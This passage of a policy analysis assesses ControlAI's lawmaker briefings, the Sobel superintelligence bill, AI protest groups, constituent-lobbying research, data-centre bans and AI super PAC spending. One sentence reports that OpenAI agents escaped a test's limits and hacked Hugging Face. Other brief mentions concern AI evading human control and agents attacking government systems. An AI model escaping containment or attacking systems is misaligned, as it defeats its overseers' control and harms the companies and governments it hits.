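| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 | Backed a bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 0.7–2.8 | Signed open letters |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 | Backed a referendum |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
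| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 0.1–0.2 | Joined a caucus |
| Results UK (an advocacy charity) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 0.1 | Joined informal parliamentary groups |

ControlAI did well on this measure, but Zero Hour may have done better. The gap is clearer when counting only MPs, who can pass a bill through the Commons. ControlAI recruited about one MP per staff-month, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for Zero Hour and 1.5 to 2.4 for the People's Pledge.

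Both of those campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked, so the claim that ControlAI started from further behind is reasonable. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and more than 75,000 registered supporters helped it put pressure on MPs. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and signed up Boris Johnson within ten days, when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI started.

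The comparison is weaker on what each campaign asked for. lgonza rates both asks as "high", but an MP who backed Zero Hour's bill had to defend its contents, while ControlAI's statement had no clauses to defend. It would be fairer to compare Zero Hour's 246 with the far smaller number of lawmakers who later supported ControlAI's own bill.

Long lists can also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost most of their seats in the 2024 election. ControlAI has recruited from several parties, so one party's defeat would hurt it less. What lawmakers do after signing matters more, and by that measure the Big Ask and the People's Pledge have been far more successful. The Big Ask helped to win a climate law, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU.

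### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI wanted to prohibit superintelligence well before it asked British lawmakers to call for a ban. By August 2026 it was asking openly. *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, stated that the way to prevent extinction was to prohibit superintelligence, and further down that over 125 UK lawmakers supported "our campaign". A visitor could easily have concluded that all of them wanted a ban, although the statement they had signed called only for regulation.

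ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains the harder demand, a ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also create powers to monitor and control AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, agreed to introduce the bill.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Even if all of them had signed the earlier statement, around 20 of its 93 Westminster signatories didn't sign the letter. Some may have been away, and some may have objected to a ban. If the two lists do overlap that much, ControlAI kept most of its supporters while asking for a good deal more.

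### Debates in Parliament

ControlAI counts two House of Lords debates among its results. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January 2026, and told the House that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether ministers would propose an international moratorium. He opened by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), which is much better evidence of the group's influence than the debate's timing or subject.

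Such debates don't bind the government, but a minister has to answer. Five days after Hunt's debate, Baroness Berger asked when the government thought superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong, replying for ministers, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Campaigners can quote an answer like this to lawmakers who think the subject is science fiction.

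Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can't hold votes (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead the main chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November 2026 (Davies, 2026). He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international cooperation.

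### NC12, the emergency shutdown amendment

ControlAI's supporters made their first attempt to change the law in March 2026, with an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted new clause 12, or NC12, with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. They included two MPs who rarely agree, John McDonnell from the Labour left and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

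NC12 would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency". This means a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies and consider superintelligence in that report.

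The power would be useful in a crisis, but a company could keep building more capable systems until one looked likely. It would also cover only data centres in Britain, so the minister couldn't switch off an AI running in Texas that was causing an emergency in Leeds.

The amendment also defines superintelligence as AI that can, on its own, endanger national security, evade human control "and upend international stability". ControlAI pointed out that this could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. A court might decide that "and" requires all three abilities. If so, a system that had evaded human control but couldn't upend international stability would fall outside the definition.

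The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. In November one of its committees still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt AI deployment as a gap in Britain's rules, which suggests that ministers had not gained NC12's powers by then.

### The Sobel bill and the government's refusal

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament (2026) lists it after an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel–Palestine and online safety. The government had already decided not to support the bill.

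The letter to Burnham followed three days later. Stan noted that its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Such a list makes the idea hard to dismiss as a fringe concern. But several of the best-known signatories, including Butler, Arlene Foster and Zac Goldsmith, sit in the Lords, and the bill had to get through the Commons first.

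The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later told an event at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country didn't have the energy or data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

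This is a weak argument. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain may have to pay damages to the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A company could also avoid the problem by buying licences. The shortage of data centres would last only until somebody built more.

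Narayan (2026) took a more flexible position in writing on 23 September, telling Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government had therefore rejected this bill but had not ruled out all other legislation.

Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November, but it very probably got no proper debate that day. Lake's debate took place six days later, and Davies described it as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would have been wrong if MPs had just debated Sobel's bill there. Bills without government support usually stall at this stage.

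### The committee report of 18 November

Five days after that Friday, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a much more detailed case for regulating AI. The committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in Britain's rules and made recommendations on each.

Several of the gaps concern what the government can find out. It has no statutory right of access to models, companies don't have to report incidents, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims. The committee praised Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee also found insufficient controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, and no government power to restrict or halt deployment.

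Closing the second group of gaps would create binding limits, provided that Parliament attached penalties. The committee thought that Britain might need five approaches together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

Parts of the report are close to what ControlAI wanted. The power to halt deployment resembles NC12, and the committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure a convention, much as the letter to Burnham had asked. But Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the committee could have taken the G20 idea from him rather than from the letter.

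The committee's general approach is also quite different from ControlAI's. ControlAI's bill would stop a technology that the group thinks nobody can make safe, while the committee wants safeguards that would allow AI to continue. The committee's summary contains no call to prohibit superintelligence. The MPs want AI to spread through the economy, citing estimates that it could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argue that this won't happen unless people trust AI.

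The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also cited whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts, and warnings from national security officials as reasons for opening its inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first hearing, on 13 October, began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by representatives of four AI companies, and then AISI and senior officials.

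Those events were making other MPs act too. In July OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the hack on 4 September, four days before Sobel introduced his bill. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 16 September that Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit Anthropic, to give evidence. Reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada added to the pressure that autumn.

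ControlAI therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the business committee's report, but it may have contributed indirectly. It had spent nearly two years briefing dozens of MPs on how people might lose control of AI, and those MPs may have taken the Hugging Face incident more seriously as a result. Evidence submitted by ControlAI would show that the committee had heard its case, but not that the case had changed anyone's mind.

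The Joint Committee on Human Rights has closer links to the campaign, since Sobel chairs it and Swayne is one of its 12 members. On 14 September it called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Recruiting a committee chair helps a campaign much more than recruiting an ordinary backbencher. However, the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals largely with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. Sobel may also have joined ControlAI's campaign because of an existing interest in AI, in which case the committee might have done the same work without the campaign.

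Burnham moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November. Answering questions from senior MPs, the prime minister said that humans had to remain in control of AI and set out four principles: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. Byrne told him that these echoed the committee's report. In the transcript, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham attributes the shift to AISI, to conversations with AI companies including Anthropic, and to discussions with other leaders. The day before the session, AISI had written that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

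This counts against ControlAI's view that insiders achieve little. The institute and the companies had direct access to the prime minister, and Burnham credited them for the change. ControlAI's meeting with the prime minister's office probably took place under Burnham's predecessor. But Burnham had announced principles, which aren't legally binding, and campaigners may still need many MPs to turn them into a bill.

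### The Canadian campaign

ControlAI repeated the method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The group says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre from FLI, Malo Bourgon from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two people from ControlAI. The hearings put extinction risk on the parliamentary record, but they are less useful as a guide to expert opinion because several witnesses came from organisations that already wanted a ban.

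ControlAI also made the harder request of Canadian lawmakers from the start. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* summarises a text that urges Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. This goes further than the British statement, which didn't mention a prohibition. But the regime would have to be negotiated first, so no company would face a limit until other countries had agreed to one.

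By August 2026 ControlAI claimed more than 30 Canadian supporters. They include the Liberal MPs Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former cabinet ministers, along with four Conservative MPs and several senators. These came from about 100 meetings, a lower rate than in Britain, as one would expect for a request that was harder to agree to.

The rate at which ControlAI persuades individual lawmakers may be lower still, because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party with about 20 seats. If ControlAI counts each of them, one party's decision could account for more than half of its Canadian total. The party's support could still help the campaign, since a party that adopts a position can instruct its MPs to vote for it.

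Canada would be a good place to measure what the briefings achieve. One person can't meet every lawmaker at once, so ControlAI could choose at random whom to approach first, then check whether those lawmakers raised superintelligence in Parliament more often than the ones still waiting. Its staff would be somewhat less free to start with the most promising lawmakers, but the comparison would separate the effect of the briefings from that of the news.

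## Protest and constituent pressure

ControlAI's briefings reach only lawmakers who agree to meet. Other campaigners try to reach the rest through marches and messages from constituents. Experiments suggest that a few emails or phone calls can change votes on little-known state bills, but swaying Congress on AI is much harder. Protests about AI have so far been small. Local campaigns against data centres involve many more people, most of whom want something other than a limit on AI.

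### From the street to a vote

Lawmakers can see from a poll how many people hold an opinion, but a phone call also shows them that someone cared enough to call. To change a vote, a message has to come from the lawmaker's own district, get past the staff who sort the mail, and reveal something the lawmaker didn't know. While a bill sits in committee, there is no vote to change yet, so constituents can only ask their representative to co-sponsor it or to press the chair for a hearing.

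A march works less directly. It can attract news coverage, embarrass a company, or bring together people who then organise in their own districts. It can fail if reporters ignore it, the marchers all live in one city, or the public dislikes their tactics.

### Emails and phone calls

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, ran the first of two main experiments with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education campaign group 50CAN, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked its supporters to email only the legislators in one group. Bergan (2023) recalled in *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

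A 20-point effect is very large for so few emails. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average at about three per legislator. But each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, and an equivalent campaign in a US House district would need roughly 760 emails. The 20-point estimate is also imprecise. With 60 legislators in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be far smaller.

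The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to support it to their legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and the number of calls made no detectable difference.

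Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on a more publicised and polarising issue. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, noted that there was little other campaigning on the anti-bullying bill, so the calls may have been most of what legislators heard about it. Members of Congress, by contrast, hear about AI from companies, donors and the news. But the parties' positions on AI are still fairly unsettled, as they were on bullying. The experiments are probably a better guide to an obscure AI bill in a state legislature than to a national ban on superintelligence.

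*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million. Its model treats each extra message as equally useful, although in Michigan the first few calls seem to have had all the effect. It also assumes that a vote will take place.

### When lawmakers discount the messages

Email lets a campaign generate 10,000 messages with little more effort than 100, so a full inbox no longer proves that many people care. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) reports a survey of state legislators in which message volume had no effect on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. A few calls from real constituents are quite different from a flood of identical emails, which may explain why this result seems to contradict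 Bergan's experiments. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* found that comments submitted through New Hampshire's official website seemed to make no difference to most bills, though they may have influenced some lesser-known or less partisan ones.

Lawmakers are also quick to dismiss people who disagree with them. Bergan and two colleagues showed local officials an email about the minimum wage from a fictional constituent. Officials who disagreed with the email thought its writer understood the issue less well, was less sincere and was less representative of the community, and they were more likely to think it was a form letter. Officials thought the writer understood the issue better when the email cited a study.

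*Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a form letter from the American environmental group Food & Water Watch, supports the Sanders–Casar bill and takes a minute or two to send to Congress. It quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on the dangers of AI, which may help. But it misspells "Anthropic" twice, and a congressional office that received 500 letters with the same mistake would easily recognize them as copies of a form letter.

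Campaigns also have to persuade supporters to write to their representatives. In 2019 the main British campaign against Brexit randomly assigned 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them to receive one of four emails or none. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that such emails affect how many people write to their MP. They didn't test whether the MPs changed their minds.

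Frightening people may make them harder to mobilise. 50CAN describes experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a warning about the recipients' own health or food made them more favourable to environmental action, but it cut the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline think the warnings made people more protective of their own time and money. Campaigners who lead with human extinction might have the same difficulty, although the prospect of extinction gives people less reason to save money.

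### The AI protest groups

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful AI through legal protests, letters and meetings. In June 2025, about 60 people came to its mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office, where the group accused the company of breaking a promise on safety testing. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers made much the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI released. The protest may have been less important than the letter-writing that followed, but the case shows that a small group can get lawmakers to take up a narrow complaint.

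The campaign's largest protests have been in London. On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, put the crowd in the thousands. The lower figure is more believable because organisers rarely undercount their own march.

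The marchers asked company bosses, not MPs, to back a pause. They came for different reasons, including safety, jobs, art and democracy, and agreed mainly on slowing AI down, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 1,000 people joined another PauseAI rally on 21 November. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only "hundreds" at the same rally. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, another British group, organised a march to Downing Street on 5 December, which Mills reported drew hundreds. The marchers wanted a halt to data centre expansion as well as regulation.

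*One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the group's progress, describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster. Starting from 300 in February, that rate would have produced about 710 marchers by 21 November. The higher count exceeds that figure, but the lower one may not. At the same rate, a march would reach a million people around the end of 2032. A commenter pointed out that the number of dedicated volunteers would have to grow too. PauseAI has also used its events to prepare supporters for lobbying. After one weekend with speakers including Brando Benifei, who helped write the EU's AI Act, several participants met their own members of the European Parliament.

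American protests have been more scattered. Two days after the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Irreplaceable then organised a national walkout on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where activists called for better regulation from Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development.

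StopAI, a smaller group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and breaks the law to draw attention to this demand. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted a 68-year-old member of trespassing and other offences for chaining and locking the headquarters. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in the city to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone previously associated with StopAI. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

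### What the Tea Party rallies achieved

It is hard to measure whether protests change policy, because people protest more where opinion is already moving their way. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to address this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 American counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain kept some people at home, so the study compared rainy and dry places that had been equally likely to have rain that day.

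Where the weather was dry, the movement grew stronger and more people voted Republican in 2010. An increase in attendance of 0.1% of the local population, or about 700 people in an average congressional district, raised the Republican vote share by 1.9 points. Incumbent representatives voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire. When the analysis was repeated as a check with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, none produced as large an effect.

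Rain might have mattered in other ways, such as making the rallies look worse on television. Still, this is unusually good evidence that protests can cause political change. Madestam and colleagues think people met at the rallies, formed local groups and persuaded their neighbours. They doubt that politicians were simply learning what voters thought, because the weather is unrelated to public opinion and the effect on politicians' votes didn't fade.

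AI protests don't yet have the Tea Party's local reach. If 1,000 people did march in November, that was fewer than two for each British constituency, and many of them probably lived in London. The Tea Party also had well-funded national organisations and a party ready to win its supporters' votes. The October walkout was closer to the Tea Party's approach than another march past OpenAI would have been, because it had sites around the country.

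### Whether radicals help moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. As a radical flank, StopAI could help PauseAI and ControlAI by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making everyone who worries about AI look dangerous.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, not radical demands. These tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme by comparison, and people identified with it more. If the same is true of AI, a group that uses moderate tactics to seek a permanent ban does little to increase support for a group that seeks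 licensing.

Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. But the researchers couldn't randomly choose who heard about the protest. The annual UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, and people who followed news about it may have become more aware of both groups.

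Extreme tactics do more harm when the outcome measured is support for the cause as a whole. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme protests made people identify less with the movement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the work, covered tactics including blocking traffic and damaging property. Activists were willing to use such tactics partly because they expected to win public support.

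These findings are compatible, since someone can like a movement less and still prefer its moderate members. But a radical flank doesn't reliably raise support for moderates. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates among 485 people reading about a British university's catering, but among 455 people reading about an American campaign against fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

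Extreme tactics are therefore most likely to help when the public can tell the groups apart and a moderate group is ready to benefit. They are more likely to hurt when news coverage treats the groups as one, or when campaigners need voters to support the cause itself. The AI campaign looks closer to the second situation, since few voters have heard of PauseAI or StopAI and the names are easy to confuse. None of these experiments measured how legislators responded, and a lawmaker who fears association with a threat or a crime may avoid the moderates too.

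### Opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have had far more success with local governments. Between 2023 and June 2026, American communities passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans, most of them in 2026 and many in the Midwest and South (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Voters favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). A week later, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until the following June.

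State governments have been more cautious. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In August, governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

The number of bans is a poor measure of how much construction they have stopped. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the affected capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online in 2027. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gave a more impressive figure of $64 billion in planned investment halted between July and September 2026.

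Many places ban data centres before anyone has proposed one (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026), so their bans have no project to delay. Developers can also give up on a hostile town that has no ban. The $64 billion in halted investment might represent only one or two gigawatts of AI capacity, since industry estimates in 2025 put the cost of a gigawatt, including chips, at roughly $35 billion to $60 billion. Some of that investment will probably reappear in another county.

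Most local opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and a company can address many of these concerns without changing the models it trains. Chang noted that communities often used a pause to reconsider their policies and negotiate benefits. That is a sensible use of local power, but residents can bargain only if they are willing to let the data centre open eventually.

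Local opposition to data centers could slow frontier AI if it became widespread enough to cause a national shortage of computing power. It might also bring campaigners many supporters who already know how to turn people out for council meetings. Someone who distrusts a technology company over its water use may be more willing to listen to a warning about superintelligence, though there is little direct evidence of how many people this applies to.

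### The moratorium bill and Food & Water Watch

Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the two causes with their data-centre bill of March 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. In announcing it, they cited more than 100 local moratoriums and proposals in 12 states (Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading a data centre that develops or runs AI "at scale". It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or with server racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each.

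To end the pause, Congress would have to pass laws meeting a long list of conditions. One condition, federal approval of AI products before release, would limit AI itself. The others would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the wealth it creates, prevent higher electricity bills and environmental damage, let communities reject a data centre, end subsidies and require union jobs. Almost everyone who dislikes data centres would want at least one of these conditions met. Because the laws must meet all of them, even a law that made AI perfectly safe would not end the pause if it did not also require union jobs.

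The bill has several gaps as a limit on frontier AI. Existing data centres could keep running, and better algorithms would let companies train more capable models on the same chips. The approval condition covers products before release, so a laboratory could still use a dangerous model internally. The draft sets no fines or prison terms for building illegally, although the energy secretary could inspect sites and hold up future permits.

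To address the objection about China, the bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The ban would also cut off many American allies, including Britain, which has no general requirement for approval before release.

Food & Water Watch has moved from opposing data centres towards campaigning for limits on AI itself. In December 2025 it helped lead more than 230 groups in asking Congress for a national moratorium on data centres, mostly on environmental grounds. By the autumn of 2026 it was campaigning for the Sanders–Casar bill and citing a greater than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In its form letter, the group blames the same executives for reckless AI development and for "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers". Daily Kos, a progressive website, has promoted its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence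 Act*.

Food & Water Watch's involvement gives the campaign for a ban an established organisation with experience in organising letter-writing and protests. It may also push the campaign further to the left. The group's partners in the October walkout included the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Public Citizen, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Opposition to data centres has spread through conservative areas partly because residents could treat it as a local matter. An Oklahoma councillor who wants to keep a data centre away from the water supply may not want to join a coalition with these groups.

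## Elections and industry opposition

Campaigners who want a limit on AI have to compete with companies that can hire lobbyists, meet ministers regularly and pay for election adverts. The companies' biggest advantage is access to government in Britain and money in the United States. But in 2026, AI money in the US went to both sides of the argument over regulation, and a good deal of it supported candidates who lost.

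### Access to British ministers

lgonza and a co-author went through ministers' published lists of meetings and the official register of consultant lobbyists for October 2024 to December 2025. Of the 530 or more AI-related meetings that they counted across government, 314 took place at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others in the department's AI meetings by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices together had 28 and ControlAI had none.

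Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had three each. The register doesn't cover in-house lobbyists, so the total lobbying effort was larger.

The 530 meetings aren't directly comparable with ControlAI's 160 or so briefings. ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, and MPs don't have to publish their meetings, so nobody knows how many backbenchers the companies also briefed. The lists also leave out special advisers and informal contact. The authors' ties to ControlAI gave them a reason to look for an imbalance, but their figures come from public records that anyone can check.

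Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and a department that wants investment will meet many of them whatever its views on safety. But a minister who hears almost nine industry voices for every one from outside industry will probably learn more about what a limit would cost than about what it might prevent.

### The super PACs

In the United States, the most visible industry spending goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. The largest one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

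Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' election spending. Its arm Think Big supports Democrats, and its arm American Mission supports Republicans. By mid-March 2026 American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). A related non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

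Leading the Future told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. The total reached $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, and four people had given $75 million of that, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network advertises more than $140 million, which includes its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

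OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans act in a personal capacity. Some of its staff were still unhappy. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that by October Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers.

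The main rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its non-profit, Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs and received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Public First and Leading the Future spent a combined $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

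Both networks mostly backed winners. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

These records are less impressive than they look, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by funding candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, whose publicised success rate in 2026 was about 92%, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates. AI and cryptocurrency groups also "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March, according to Fortune (2026).

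### Why Alex Bores lost

The two networks fought directly in only one primary, for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Pluribus News (2026). Most of that came from Public First.

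Bores lost the primary on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote and Bores came a close second.

The attacks may have worked, since $8 million of hostile advertising could have made the difference in a close race. But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much, and Leading the Future didn't claim credit. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, took this silence as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). A simpler explanation is that Leading the Future had little to celebrate, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres.

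Calvin thinks the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, since national attention helps a little-known candidate. But almost $19 million spent in his support also helped him, and without polls taken between the start of the attacks and the start of that spending, it's hard to know which mattered more.

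A third explanation has little to do with AI. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). This is probably the best explanation, because it doesn't require either network's spending to have been decisive. The result certainly wasn't a vote against regulating AI, since the top two candidates agreed about it.

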